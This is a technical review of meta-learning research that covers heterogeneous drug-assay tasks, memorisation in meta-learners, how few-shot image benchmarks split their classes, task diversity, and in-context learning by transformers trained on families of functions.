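The first experiment used kinases, a large family of enzymes. The researchers used measurements of 645 compounds on many human kinases to fit a statistical model to each kinase. They then generated artificial assays from these models, so they knew the true relationship in every one. Training began with 5,000 assays of kinases from one small subfamily, EPHA, and all the test assays came from EPHA too. The researchers then added another 5,000 assays, either from EPHA, from more distantly related tyrosine kinases, or from kinases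 that are not tyrosine kinases. The added assays had the same compounds and sizes in all three cases, so only the kinases differed.

They tried seven methods, including MAML, with support sets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 measurements, for 28 comparisons. Adding EPHA assays improved predictions in 25 of them. Adding assays of other tyrosine kinases made predictions worse in 24, and adding the most distant kinases made them worse in 26, even though the training data had doubled. A second measure, which also accounts for how confident the predictions were, showed the same pattern more weakly, with declines in 15 and 18 of 24 comparisons. These findings agree with Liu's theoretical result that a bound can get worse when training includes more weakly related tasks, and show the effect in actual errors.

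The researchers propose MetaHeta, which gives the model data from up to five related assays along with the support set. When the target protein is known, these can be assays of the same protein or a close relative. Otherwise, a language model converts each assay's written description into a vector, and the system picks assays with similar vectors. MetaHeta combines the measurements from the related assays into one long sequence, labels each one with its assay, and makes its predictions without changing its weights.

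An older method, ICICL-TNP, also uses related assays but represents a task differently. It compresses the support set into a small set of vectors, and each related assay into a separate set of 64. The model first updates the related-assay vectors with information from the support vectors, then updates the support vectors with information from the related-assay vectors. It predicts the activity of new compounds from the updated support vectors. Measurements from two related assays can therefore influence each other only indirectly.

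The second experiment used real assays from the FS-Mol benchmark. Its measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average of the support set, and negative for predictions worse than that average.

| Method | 4 measurements | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | −0.214 | −0.022 | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| ST-MAML | −0.048 | 0.043 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| ADKF-IFT (shared features, separate fit for each task) | 0.060 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.265 |
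| ICICL-TNP | 0.069 | 0.117 | 0.155 | 0.131 |
| Frequent Hitters (ignores the support set) | 0.086 | 0.095 | 0.123 | 0.131 |
| MetaHeta | 0.129 | 0.140 | 0.187 | 0.228 |

Frequent Hitters is a plain network trained on all the assays pooled. It ignores the support set and predicts which compounds tend to be active in general, yet it beat MAML and ST-MAML, which adapt to each assay, at every support-set size. With four measurements, predicting their average for every compound would also have beaten MAML.

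MetaHeta was the only method to beat Frequent Hitters at all four sizes, but its scores were still low, and ADKF-IFT overtook it at 32 measurements. MetaHeta also receives far more data about each new task than MAML does, since each related assay can supply up to 512 measurements. The comparison with ICICL-TNP is fairer because both received the same related assays. Extra data alone were not enough. A random forest, a standard method built from decision trees, scored about −0.2 at every size when trained on the support set and the same related assays. When MetaHeta received assays related to a different task, its score with four measurements fell from 0.129 to −0.256.

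The researchers also tested MetaHeta on EPHB kinases, a sister subfamily absent from training, with EPHA assays as the related data. With four measurements, it achieved half the R² of an ideal predictor that knew how the data were generated, while the next best method achieved an eighth. With 32 measurements, the two best methods were almost equal, at about a third. Related assays were most useful when the task had very little data of its own.

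In a third test, on eight more assays, each method started from four weakly active compounds and chose new ones to examine over ten rounds. The activities were already on record, so no new laboratory work was needed. MetaHeta was the only method to find a compound from the most active 5% in every assay.

MetaHeta avoids fixing the number of task types in advance, but it assumes that related assays exist and that the system can recognise them. When assays needed very similar descriptions to count as related, many tasks had none left and accuracy fell. The mathematical justification for MetaHeta assumes exact probability calculations, which a trained network only approximates.

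### When a system stops using the support set

Frequent Hitters ignores the support set by design, but a meta-learner can end up ignoring it by accident. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) explains how. If the query alone is enough to identify its training task, a network can learn the answers for every training task without using the support set. Yin and colleagues call memorisation complete when, given the query and the shared weights, the prediction carries no information about the support set.

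Standard image benchmarks prevent this by shuffling the labels. A heron may be class 1 in one task and class 4 in the next, so the model can learn the correct number only from the support set. Yin and colleagues call such tasks mutually exclusive, because no single fixed model can solve them all.

Their pose-prediction experiment has no such protection. Each task is one object, each input is a greyscale image of that object after a rotation, and the answer is the object's angle from its standard pose, which is chosen arbitrarily for each object. With few training objects, a network can learn to recognise each one, memorise its standard pose, and predict the angles correctly without the support set. For a new object, it needs the support set to work out the standard pose. Yin and colleagues found that MAML often converged to this memorised solution, as did the conditional neural process, a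 method that summarises the support set in a vector and feeds it to the predictor. Across their experiments, performance on new tasks was in some cases close to random.

This differs from ordinary overfitting because a network that has memorised the objects can still do well on new images of them. A test on new images of the training objects would therefore miss the problem. MAML still takes gradient steps on the new object's support set, but from a poor starting point, whereas the conditional neural process has never learned to use its summary vector, so it largely ignores the information in the support set.

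Shuffling cannot solve the problem everywhere. Yin and colleagues give the example of a medication recommender in which each patient is a task and the patient's past responses are the support set. Shuffling prescriptions among symptoms would destroy the link the system must learn. If the system memorises its training patients instead of learning to use their histories, it will treat a new patient much as an ordinary model trained on pooled records would.

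Their remedy rests on the observation that memorising all the tasks takes more information than learning to read a support set. They add a penalty to the training loss in one of two ways. The first passes each query through a noisy internal code z and minimises

query loss + β · KL(code for this query ‖ fixed noise)

The KL divergence measures how far the code's distribution is from noise unrelated to the query. Penalizing this divergence, with strength β, limits how much the network can work out from the query alone. This version sometimes failed, perhaps because the network stored the answer in a small part of the code and so incurred little penalty.

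The second version adds noise to the shared weights and penalises the information they hold about the training tasks. It applies only to weights that adaptation leaves unchanged, so the network can still process the support set freely. Yin and colleagues report large improvements for both MAML and the conditional neural process on tasks of this kind, while ordinary regularisation did not solve the problem. The method assumes that the support set contains the information the penalty removes. If some information is only in the query, a large β could remove that too.

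### When differences between tasks help

Memorisation happens when the training tasks conflict too little. Shuffling the labels gives the same picture different correct answers in different tasks, which teaches the system to adapt. Differences between tasks can also help more directly.

*Is Meta-Learning Out?*, for example, compares a single model trained on tasks with varying numbers of classes with separate models, each trained for one number of classes. On Omniglot's characters, the single model reached 93.27%, and the separate models averaged 92.86%. On miniImageNet, with 5 to 10 classes, the figures were 44.09% and 41.63%. The improvement on characters is small, and part of it may be due to the single model's larger and more varied supply of training tasks. The single model also needed a variable number of outputs, which it got from an output layer divided into groups that each act as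 a classifier.

The number of classes was the only deliberate difference between these tasks. All the images in each experiment came from one dataset, and the features that distinguish five characters also help distinguish twenty. In the kinase experiment, by contrast, the added assays had different underlying rules, and they made predictions worse even though the compounds were the same. Meta-training also contributed to the result on characters, since an ordinary multi-task model trained on the same mixture without an inner adaptation stage reached only 72.95%.

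## Few-shot image benchmarks and the resemblance they hide

In most image benchmarks for few-shot learning, the test classes never appear in training, so a system that does well has learned something it can use on new classes. But the new classes usually come from the same collection of images as the old ones, so a high score is only weak evidence that the system would do well on other kinds of images.

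### How benchmarks split their classes

Omniglot's 50 alphabets contain 1,623 characters, with 20 drawings of each. miniImageNet contains 100 classes of colour photographs, with 600 photographs of each. Its usual split has 64 classes for training, 16 for validation (choosing settings and which saved version of the system to test) and 20 for testing. Researchers build training tasks only from the training classes and test tasks only from the test classes. CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of small photographs, also uses this class-disjoint protocol.

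Separate classes can still look alike. Every Omniglot image is a black-and-white pen drawing. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* points out that miniImageNet includes house finches and robins, meerkats and ferrets, and two kinds of sailing boat. If the test classes are bird species, the training classes may include other birds from the same dataset.

### How a prototypical network classifies

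Several of the experiments below use prototypical networks, which belong to the family of systems that learn a comparison. A prototypical network handles a new task in three steps:

1. It turns every support image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers.
2. It averages the support embeddings of each class. This average is the class's prototype.
3. It turns the query image into an embedding and chooses the class with the nearest prototype.

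Real embeddings contain many numbers, but this example uses only two. Suppose two heron photographs have embeddings (1, 4) and (3, 4), and two jay photographs have (4, 1) and (4, 3). The prototypes are (2, 4) for herons and (4, 2) for jays. A query at (3, 4) has a squared distance of 1 from the heron prototype and 5 from the jay prototype, so the system classifies it as a heron. To get probabilities, the system weights each class by e to the power of minus the squared distance, which gives heron a probability of e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻⁵), or about 98%. Meta-training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct class.

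The weights stay fixed on a new task, so adaptation consists only of taking averages. The method also works with any number of classes.

### Training on another dataset

In *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego measured how much the resemblance between training and test images matters. They used eight datasets: Omniglot, miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS, a set of medical images, and four collections of written symbols, including music notation and Egyptian hieroglyphs. Each dataset in turn supplied the test tasks, and the systems trained in one of three ways:

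- on other classes of the same dataset
- on a different dataset with no classes in common
- on nothing except the support set of the test task

The systems were matching networks, prototypical networks and relation networks, the last of which replace the distance with a learned measure of similarity. Earlier training on the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points over no earlier training, and earlier training on a different dataset raised it by 23.75. The 9.66-point difference is a rough estimate of how much the usual protocol overstates the accuracy a user could expect without such closely related data.

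That average comes mostly from written symbols. On Omniglot and the four symbol collections, earlier training on the same dataset added about 37 to 46 points, always more than earlier training on a different one. On photographs, both kinds of training helped less, and the difference between them was only 2.98 points on CIFAR-FS and 2.02 on miniImageNet.

Results on Omniglot also show how much accuracy depends on which other dataset is used for training. In 5-way 1-shot tasks, accuracy was 62.3% after training on Omniglot and averaged 43.4% over the seven other sources, with the worst about 27 points below Omniglot. In 20-way 5-shot tasks, training on Omniglot gave 61.7%, while the other sources averaged 53.8% and ranged from 45.5% to 72.6%. The best source beat Omniglot by almost 11 points, so training on the same dataset used for testing is not always best. Another collection of characters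 might do better because Omniglot has only 20 drawings of each character, whereas the Greek collection in the experiment has about 1,500 on average.

These scores are low for Omniglot. MAML scored 93.5% on 5-way problems from new alphabets in experiments by Collins and colleagues. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues tested three architectures dating from 2016 to 2018, trained them on only 4,000 tasks, and reduced all images to 40 by 40 pixels. The gap could be quite different for a stronger system.

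Extra training on the support set also narrows the gap. It raised accuracy by an average of 7.69 points for systems trained on a different dataset, but by only 1.37 points for those trained on the same one. With one example per class, it slightly lowered the accuracy of systems trained on the same dataset, possibly because they overfitted to the few images. The 9.66-point figure was measured before this extra training.

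Training on a different dataset doesn't require labels. In the better of two label-free methods, each image is its own class. Copies of the image with small rotations, crops or colour changes form the support set, and the original is the query. After extra training on the support set, this method scored 27.71 points higher than a model with no earlier training, compared with a gain of 27.97 points when real labels were used. The other method grouped similar images into 1,000 artificial classes and gained 24.98 points.

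The choice of dataset made a larger difference than the labels did, with the best source beating the worst by 11.2 points on average. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues therefore built a score to predict the best source before training on it. The score combines many measures of similarity between datasets, such as image brightness, number of classes, and how far their embeddings overlap. The source it picked was a median of 1.37 points worse than the best one. But they calibrated the score on measured results for pairs of datasets and don't describe testing it on other pairs, so it may do worse on a new dataset. A much simpler rule, which prefers a source of the same broad type as the target, picked one that was a median of 2.41 points worse than the best.

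### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues consider the usual benchmarks too easy because the training and test images come from the same visual domain. In 2021, however, Setlur and colleagues described the same benchmarks as out of distribution. The papers don't contradict each other, because the first is about the kind of image and the second is about the classes that make up a task.

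| Test tasks | Setlur and colleagues | Galan-Cuenca and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New images of the training classes | in distribution | not tested |
| New classes from the same dataset | out of distribution | in domain |
| Classes from a different dataset | out of distribution | out of domain |

New classes are enough to change the task distribution. Suppose miniImageNet's training and test tasks did come from a single source. A thousand 5-way training tasks contain 5,000 classes, counting repeats. If the source had only about 100 classes, the training tasks would use nearly all of them, and the test tasks would almost certainly reuse some. If it had many thousands, the training tasks would use far more than 64. In miniImageNet, the training tasks use only 64 classes, and the test tasks reuse none of them. The random division of classes doesn't satisfy assumption 1, which is about tasks,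 because dividing classes at random doesn't divide tasks at random.

The difference affects which method looks best. Setlur and colleagues compared four methods on miniImageNet and on two benchmarks that draw training and test tasks from the same source. Two of the methods use a learned network to turn images into features and then fit a standard linear classifier to each support set.

| Method | Handwriting, new writers | Shoe preferences, 50 training tasks | miniImageNet, new classes |
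|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 94.72% | 77.67% | 76.22% |
| Features with ridge regression | 94.71% | 74.75% | 77.20% |
| Features with a support vector machine | 94.22% | 74.06% | 77.72% |
| Simplified MAML | could not run | 69.85% | 75.96% |

The prototypical network ranked first or tied for first on the handwriting and shoe benchmarks, which each have a single source, but third on miniImageNet. This could have been because photographs differ from handwriting and shoes. To check, Setlur and colleagues found about 700 unused photographs for each of miniImageNet's training classes and tested the same systems on those. The four methods then ranked in the same order as on handwriting and shoes, so the change in ranking came from the new classes in miniImageNet's standard test.

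They also tested two methods that train a network mainly by ordinary supervised learning. These beat all four meta-learners on new classes, but did not beat the best meta-learner on new photographs of the training classes. Some common training choices involved a similar trade-off. For example, training a prototypical network on tasks with more classes improved its accuracy on new classes but reduced it on the training classes.

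Rankings on new classes are also unreliable, because 20 test classes are a small sample. Setlur and colleagues compared two trained systems, whose true accuracies over 120 classes differed by 0.5 points, on 100 random draws of 20 of those classes. The worse system scored higher in 15% of the draws. When the true difference was a full point and there were 552 classes to draw from, the worse system still scored higher in 10%. With 160 test classes, it never did. Several published improvements are smaller than one point, and the support vector machine's lead over the prototypical network on miniImageNet is only 1.5 points. When the shoe tasks used attributes that had not appeared in training, which also makes them out of distribution, the prototypical network ranked first again.

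A related weakness is that validation can pick the wrong version of a system. On FC-100, another benchmark of small photographs, the version that did best on the validation classes scored between 0.7 and 1.2 points lower on the test classes than the version that did best there. That gap is about as large as many of the differences between methods.

### Measuring how alike the tasks are

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, proposed a measure that compares the tasks themselves. It uses a fixed network, whose last layer they fit to each task in turn. They then estimate how sensitive the network's output probabilities are to a small change in each of its weights. The list of sensitivities is a vector v(τ) that describes task τ. The diversity coefficient of a benchmark B is the average distance between the vectors of two randomly chosen tasks:

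div(B) = E[1 − cos(v(τ₁), v(τ₂))]

The coefficient is 0 if every task depends on the weights in the same proportions, and 1 if no two tasks depend on any of the same weights. Researchers can calculate it from a benchmark's data, unlike ν in the theory of shared features.

Miranda and colleagues compared every pair among 500 tasks from each benchmark (124,750 pairs) and repeated the measurement with four fixed networks. The coefficient was between 0.062 and 0.117 for miniImageNet and between 0.064 and 0.103 for CIFAR-FS. They call these values low because the maximum is 1. However, any two photograph tasks will probably depend on many of the same weights, so values near 1 may not be achievable in practice. It is hard to judge how low 0.1 is without the coefficient of a clearly more varied image benchmark.

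Miranda and colleagues then compared MAML with transfer learning, using the same network and optimiser for both and training both until they stopped improving. In their version of transfer learning, a network first learns to tell all 64 training classes apart, and each new task then gets only a new last layer. Earlier comparisons had favoured transfer learning, but had not always given both methods the same network. In 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, MAML scored 62.4% and transfer learning 60.1%, a difference within the margin of error. The two were also about equal on CIFAR-FS and with networks of different sizes, except in one comparison, where transfer learning did worse.

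In an artificial test by Miranda and colleagues, MAML and transfer learning performed equally well when task diversity was low, but transfer learning did better when it was high. Each class was a cloud of random points, and the researchers raised the diversity coefficient by moving the centres of the clouds outwards. The data were very simple, and the researchers left the effect of diversity to future work, so this is weak evidence about images. But it doesn't support the idea that meta-learning only needs more varied benchmarks to show its advantage.

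### Benchmarks with more variety

Meta-Dataset varies the source of the images, the number of classes and the number of examples. *FAD* (Shi, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with 13 datasets. Eight are available for training, including ImageNet, Omniglot, aircraft, fungi and quick sketches. The other five, including traffic signs and handwritten digits, appear only in the test. The table shows the average accuracy of five of the ten methods that Shi and colleagues compared.

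| Method | Eight datasets used in training | Five new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| URT | 76.7% | 62.2% |
| tri-M | 74.5% | 72.9% |
| URL | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| TSA | 80.2% | 77.2% |
| FAD | 80.9% | 79.1% |

Tri-M ranked last of the ten methods on the datasets used in training but fifth on the new ones, ahead of URL. The comparison between URL and TSA is the most informative because both use the same pre-trained network. TSA adds small layers inside it and trains them on each support set. This made almost no difference on the familiar datasets but raised accuracy by about eight points on the new ones, including a rise from 63.3% to 83.5% on traffic signs. A test on familiar datasets alone would have shown almost none of the benefit of training on the support set. FAD, the method that Shi and colleagues introduced, also trains added layers on each support set, with separate layers for coarse, medium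 and fine detail.

BSCD-FSL, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2020, moves further from everyday photographs. Its four test datasets contain satellite images (EuroSAT), diseased crops (CropDisease), skin lesions (ISIC) and chest X-rays (ChestX). *Free Lunch to Meet the Gap* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early studies of this setting, the leading few-shot methods lost a great deal of accuracy, and many did worse than a network simply trained on labelled photographs and then fine-tuned (trained a little more) on the support set.

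*Meta Omnium* (Bohdal, Tian and colleagues, 2023) also varies the form of the answer. Its 21 datasets cover four kinds of problem: classifying an image, marking which pixels belong to an object, locating points on a body such as joints, and predicting a number such as an angle. Number prediction appears only in the test. For the other three kinds, some datasets supply training tasks and others appear only in the test.

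When each system trained on one kind of problem, prototypical networks had the best average rank on both familiar and new datasets. Bohdal and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because some earlier studies had suggested that unfamiliar data require adaptation by gradient steps. Despite their average rank, prototypical networks trailed MAML in classification on new datasets, 59.4% to 61.6%, though they led on familiar ones with 70.4%.

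Training on all three kinds of problem together mostly made results worse, despite providing more data. The prototypical network's score for marking objects in new datasets fell from 57.2 to 49.7, where 100 is a perfect match. One exception was a version of MAML that sets its last layer from class prototypes. Its classification accuracy on new datasets rose from 49.7% to 63.7%, and it tied for first place with the prototypical network in the mixed setting. No method did well on the fourth kind of problem, predicting a number, and in several cases the systems did no better than always guessing the average.

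In Meta Omnium, unlike in BSCD-FSL, the best meta-learners clearly beat fine-tuning. When models were trained on classification alone, the best transfer method scored 50.8% on familiar datasets and 53.4% on new ones, well below both the prototypical network and MAML. The experimental setup may explain part of the disagreement. Bohdal and colleagues used a fairly small network, trained it only on the benchmark's own data, and allowed 20 steps of fine-tuning on one to five examples per class. Fine-tuning works better when the network has already learned good general features from a large dataset.

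### Starting from large pre-trained models

By 2026, many few-shot systems started from a pretrained network. One common choice is CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. It can classify an image without a support set by comparing the image with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog".

In *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge*, Liu, Deng and Shao (2026) tested CLIP on the four BSCD-FSL datasets. They did no meta-training. For each task, they kept the original weights fixed and used only the support set to train small additions to the image encoder. The table shows accuracy in 5-way tasks, where chance is 20%.

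| Dataset | CLIP with no support set | Fine-tuned, 1 example per class | Fine-tuned, 5 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 54.55% | 82.19% | 92.74% |
| CropDisease | 40.80% | 82.48% | 94.80% |
| ISIC | 27.08% | 35.43% | 50.55% |
| ChestX | 21.84% | 21.50% | 23.06% |

Fine-tuning on 25 images gave high accuracy on satellite images and crop diseases but was almost useless on chest X-rays. Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the class names with detailed descriptions, which raised the five-example results to 53.67% for skin lesions and 24.60% for chest X-rays. Even with a large pre-trained model, then, a handful of examples may be far too few for images unlike those it learned from.

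Large training collections also make it harder to know which tasks are new. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) starts from a network trained on ImageNet and uses tasks from Meta-Album, a collection of varied image datasets. It compares the class labels of the two and finds some exact matches. This check is manageable for ImageNet's 1,000 classes but much harder for 400 million captioned images, which may include satellite pictures and diseased leaves. Some test tasks could therefore still resemble the training data, as they can under the class-disjoint protocol, even when the test dataset looks entirely different from everyday photographs.

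There is little evidence that meta-training adds anything to fine-tuning a large pre-trained model. Liu and colleagues did not test a meta-trained version of CLIP, so their results show how well fine-tuning works alone, but not whether meta-training would improve the results. *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. It compares CLIP systems that first train on a dataset such as miniImageNet with others that learn only from the few target examples. But the two groups also differ in which parts of the model they adjust, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the earlier training. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) covers ten pre-trained networks and many ways to adapt them, but all of these methods involve fine-tuning or learning new prompts.

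*TinyViT-Batten* (2025) reports that training on few-shot tasks improved detection of Batten disease, a rare disorder, in children's brain scans. The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained network as a prototypical network on many small tasks, each with a support set of five scan images from patients and five from healthy children. Accuracy was about 4% higher than with standard transfer learning. However, each round of training had only about 405 images, and every task used the same two classes. Because the network had no other classes from which to learn how to adapt to new ones, the gain may come from a training method that suits small datasets.

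The better evidence for meta-training comes from smaller networks. In Meta Omnium, it beat fine-tuning when the network was trained without outside data. Bohdal and colleagues repeated some of the mixed-problem experiments by meta-training a network already trained on ImageNet. Prototypical networks did slightly worse at classification, falling from 66.0% to 63.5% on familiar datasets, while the MAML variant rose from 58.5% to 63.9% on familiar datasets and fell by a point on new ones. This shows that the benefits of pre-training and meta-training do not simply add together, but it does not show what meta-training contributes to a model the size of CLIP. Measuring that would require fine-tuning the same pre-trained model on the same support sets, with and without meta-training it first.

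## Transformers trained on families of simple functions

It is hard to know which test tasks are new to a model such as CLIP. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this problem by making up every task themselves. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on sequences of numbers from random mathematical functions.

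### Predicting the next output

Each task is one function f, and the model receives a prompt of this form:

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x

The transformer has to predict f(x) for the last x in the prompt, which is the query. The k pairs before it are the support set. In the main experiment, every x is a list of 20 numbers. The function multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so learning the task means working out 20 weights. Meta-training uses new random weights for every prompt and adjusts the transformer to reduce the squared error of its predictions. Afterwards, the transformer has to learn each new function in context, from the prompt alone.

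This set-up isolates the effect of the training tasks because the researchers know which functions the model trained on. They can change those functions while keeping the inputs, the network and the amount of training the same, and they can calculate the best possible predictions for comparison. With photographs, changing the dataset alters the images, the classes and the difficulty at once, and nobody knows the lowest achievable error.

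Garg and colleagues scaled the error so that always answering zero would score 1. Twenty exact examples determine the 20 weights, so least squares, the standard way to fit a linear formula, makes no error from then on. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memorizing its training functions can't explain this accuracy, because even the closest of the 32 million to the new function would have given an error of about 0.2. Another transformer, trained on only 10,000 functions, did almost as well, though the closest of those would have given an error of about 0.5.

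The transformer also coped with some support-query shifts. In one test, each of the 20 inputs kept the same sign throughout the support examples, while the query had a different pattern of signs. The error after 40 examples was only 0.004. But when Garg and colleagues tripled all the inputs, the error rose to 0.58, whereas least squares would still have been exact. The transformer had learned something close to linear regression for inputs of roughly the size it had trained on.

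Separate transformers learned other families of functions. Given 100 examples from a random decision tree, the transformer trained on such trees had an error of 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard method built on decision trees. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, which are all these trees use. Each transformer in these comparisons was tested on the family it was trained on, so the results show how well a transformer can learn one family, but not how it performs on another.

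### How many tasks it takes to stop memorising

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, investigated how many training functions a transformer needs to learn a general method. Their functions had eight weights, each prompt had up to 16 examples, and the outputs included some noise. They drew a fixed number of weight vectors before training and trained only on those, with new inputs and noise in every prompt.

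The researchers compared the transformer with two known methods. The memorising method keeps a list of all the training functions, weights each one by how well it fits the examples, and predicts with the weighted average. No method does better on the training functions. When the function can be any random draw, not just one from the list, no method does better than ridge regression, a version of least squares that allows for noise.

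For example, suppose the training functions were y = −x and y = 2x, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and the new function is y = x. After one example, x = 1 and y = 1, the memorising method gives 99.8% of the weight to y = 2x and predicts a slope of 1.99, while ridge regression predicts 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. After ten such examples, ridge regression predicts 0.98, but the memorising method predicts 2, and more such examples won't change that.

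With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the memorising method and did badly on new functions. With more, it did better on new functions than the memorising method could, and its predictions moved closer to ridge regression's. Its behaviour changed most sharply between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below that threshold, training on more prompts from the same functions made the transformer less like ridge regression. Above it, more prompts made it more like ridge regression, even though memorising would still have given a lower training error.

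The threshold therefore marks a change in the effect of further training, and a model well below it can still be useful on new functions. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, reaching about 65,000 functions for 32 weights. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of functions needed to cover the whole space, which rises exponentially. The threshold also depends on the model. A smaller transformer crossed it between 2,048 and 4,096 functions. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, also lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate.

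### Training on part of a sphere

Raventós and colleagues drew the training functions and the new ones from the same distribution. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) excluded a region of possible functions from training and tested the transformer on functions from that region.

Goddard and colleagues used functions with ten weights, scaled so that the weight vector always has length 1. Each task is therefore a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. They chose one point as the pole and trained each transformer only on tasks within a certain angle of it, which form a cap. An angle of 90° covers half the sphere, and 180° covers all of it. They trained 12 transformers, with angles from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and gave each one 50 examples per prompt. They then measured the error on tasks in narrow bands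 at different distances from the pole, as far as the opposite side of the sphere.

Transformers trained on tasks from caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and badly on tasks outside it. With caps of about 120° or wider, the error was low and nearly the same everywhere on the sphere. When the outputs included noise with a variance of 0.25, this change happened at about 135°.

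Most of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so a cap of 120° contains about 94% of all tasks, and a cap of 135° contains more than 99%. The few untested tasks are nearly the reverse of those at the pole. Goddard and colleagues also found the change near 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75% of the sphere, so the angle seems to matter more than the share of tasks covered. The change occurred at about the same angle with 2, 3 and 10 layers.

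The angle depends on the kind of function. It was about 135° for a task with yes-or-no answers. For small neural networks with 12 parameters, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how Goddard and colleagues sampled the parameters.

#### Number of tasks and width of the cap

The main experiment drew a new task for every prompt, so the number of tasks was practically unlimited. To study number and spread together, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more models. They combined the 12 angles with ten numbers of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and repeated each combination four times. They counted an error as low if it was under 1% of the largest possible error, and the results fell into three regimes:

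| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks on the opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | high error | high error |
| Many, from a narrow cap | low error | high error |
| Many, from a wide cap | low error | low error |

With too few training tasks, the model fits those tasks but cannot learn new ones, even from the same cap. With many tasks from a narrow cap, it learns new tasks from its prompt, but only if they are like those it trained on. With many tasks from a wide cap, it can learn tasks from anywhere on the sphere. The border of this last regime runs diagonally across the diagram, so the number of tasks needed to reach it depends on the width of the cap.

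The number of training tasks and their spread are therefore separate requirements. A model can train on 2,048 different tasks and still fail on tasks from the other side of the sphere because its training tasks all came from one narrow cap, much as the diversity bound for shared features would suggest. Testing it on new tasks from that cap would not reveal the failure.

### An ideal learner that cannot leave its cap

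The best possible learner for the training tasks need not be the best for other tasks, as a Bayesian learner shows. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible task, and updates the probabilities as examples arrive. If the prior matches the training distribution, no learner has a lower average error on tasks from that distribution.

Suppose the cap ends at 60° and the new task lies at 100°. The prior gives every task beyond 60° a probability of zero, and no example can raise a probability of zero. As examples accumulate, the learner settles on the closest task it considers possible. This is at 60°, on the arc that runs from the pole to the true task, so the learner ends up 40° off. (It has to allow for at least a little noise, or it would find that no task fits the examples at all.)

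For two vectors of length 1 with an angle α between them, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos α. Here it is

2 − 2 cos 40° = 2 − 2 × 0.766 = 0.47

Because the inputs are independent and have variance 1, this is also the average squared error of the predictions, apart from any noise. Always answering zero would give an error of 1, so the ideal learner removes only about half of that error, and a million more examples would not help. Least squares, which has no prior, makes no error after ten noiseless examples.

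The ideal learner still has this problem with a wider cap. When the cap is 120° and the task is at the opposite pole, it ends up 60° off, and its error of 1 is no better than that of always answering zero. Yet the transformers trained on this cap had low errors in that region. Some transformers trained on narrower caps of at least 45° also beat the ideal learner there, although they had not learned a method that works equally well everywhere.

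Goddard and colleagues point out that the transformer succeeds outside the cap because it fails to match the Bayesian solution. They leave open which prior, if any, would reproduce its behaviour. One plausible reason it fails to match is that learning the edge of a wide cap would do little to reduce training error. Ten or more noiseless examples determine the task on their own, and even with fewer, knowing that the task lies in a region covering 94% of the sphere helps little. A general method is therefore almost as good on the training tasks, and may be easier to learn. With noise, prior knowledge stays useful over more examples, which would fit the wider angle of 135° in the noisy experiment.

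### What specialised models gain

A transformer trained on a narrow cap has an advantage when examples are few. If the cap ends at 15°, predicting with the weights at the pole gives an error of at most 2 − 2 cos 15° ≈ 0.07 with no examples. Least squares with five examples of a ten-weight function has an average error of 0.5, because the examples determine only five of the ten directions.

In the experiments, too, transformers trained on caps up to about 90° beat least squares on tasks from their own caps when the prompt was short. With longer prompts the advantage disappeared, and the transformer trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares. Specialisation is therefore reasonable for a user who has very few examples and knows that new tasks will resemble the old ones.

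### Functions of a different kind

Every task on the sphere is linear, so one method can solve them all. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the form of the function changes. They trained one transformer on linear functions, one on quadratic functions and one on small neural networks, then tested each on all three kinds.

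Each transformer did well on the kind of function it was trained on and treated other functions as if they were of that kind. Given examples from a quadratic function, the transformer trained on linear functions predicted much as a linear formula fitted to those examples would. Its error peaked at about 20 examples, as the error of a linear formula with 20 weights does. Such a formula can pass exactly through 20 examples, but if the data are not linear, this may require extreme weights that make its predictions elsewhere very bad. Training on more functions of the same kind did not remove the limitation.

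Garg and colleagues had earlier trained a transformer on small neural networks, and it could also learn linear functions, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples. This is only an apparent exception, because these networks can represent linear functions and the transformer was still applying the kind of function it was trained on.

#### Choosing between kinds

A transformer trained on several kinds of function can choose between them. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer on a mix of linear functions, some using all 20 inputs and others only two. It did nearly as well on each kind as a transformer trained on that kind alone, so having to identify the kind barely hurt its performance.

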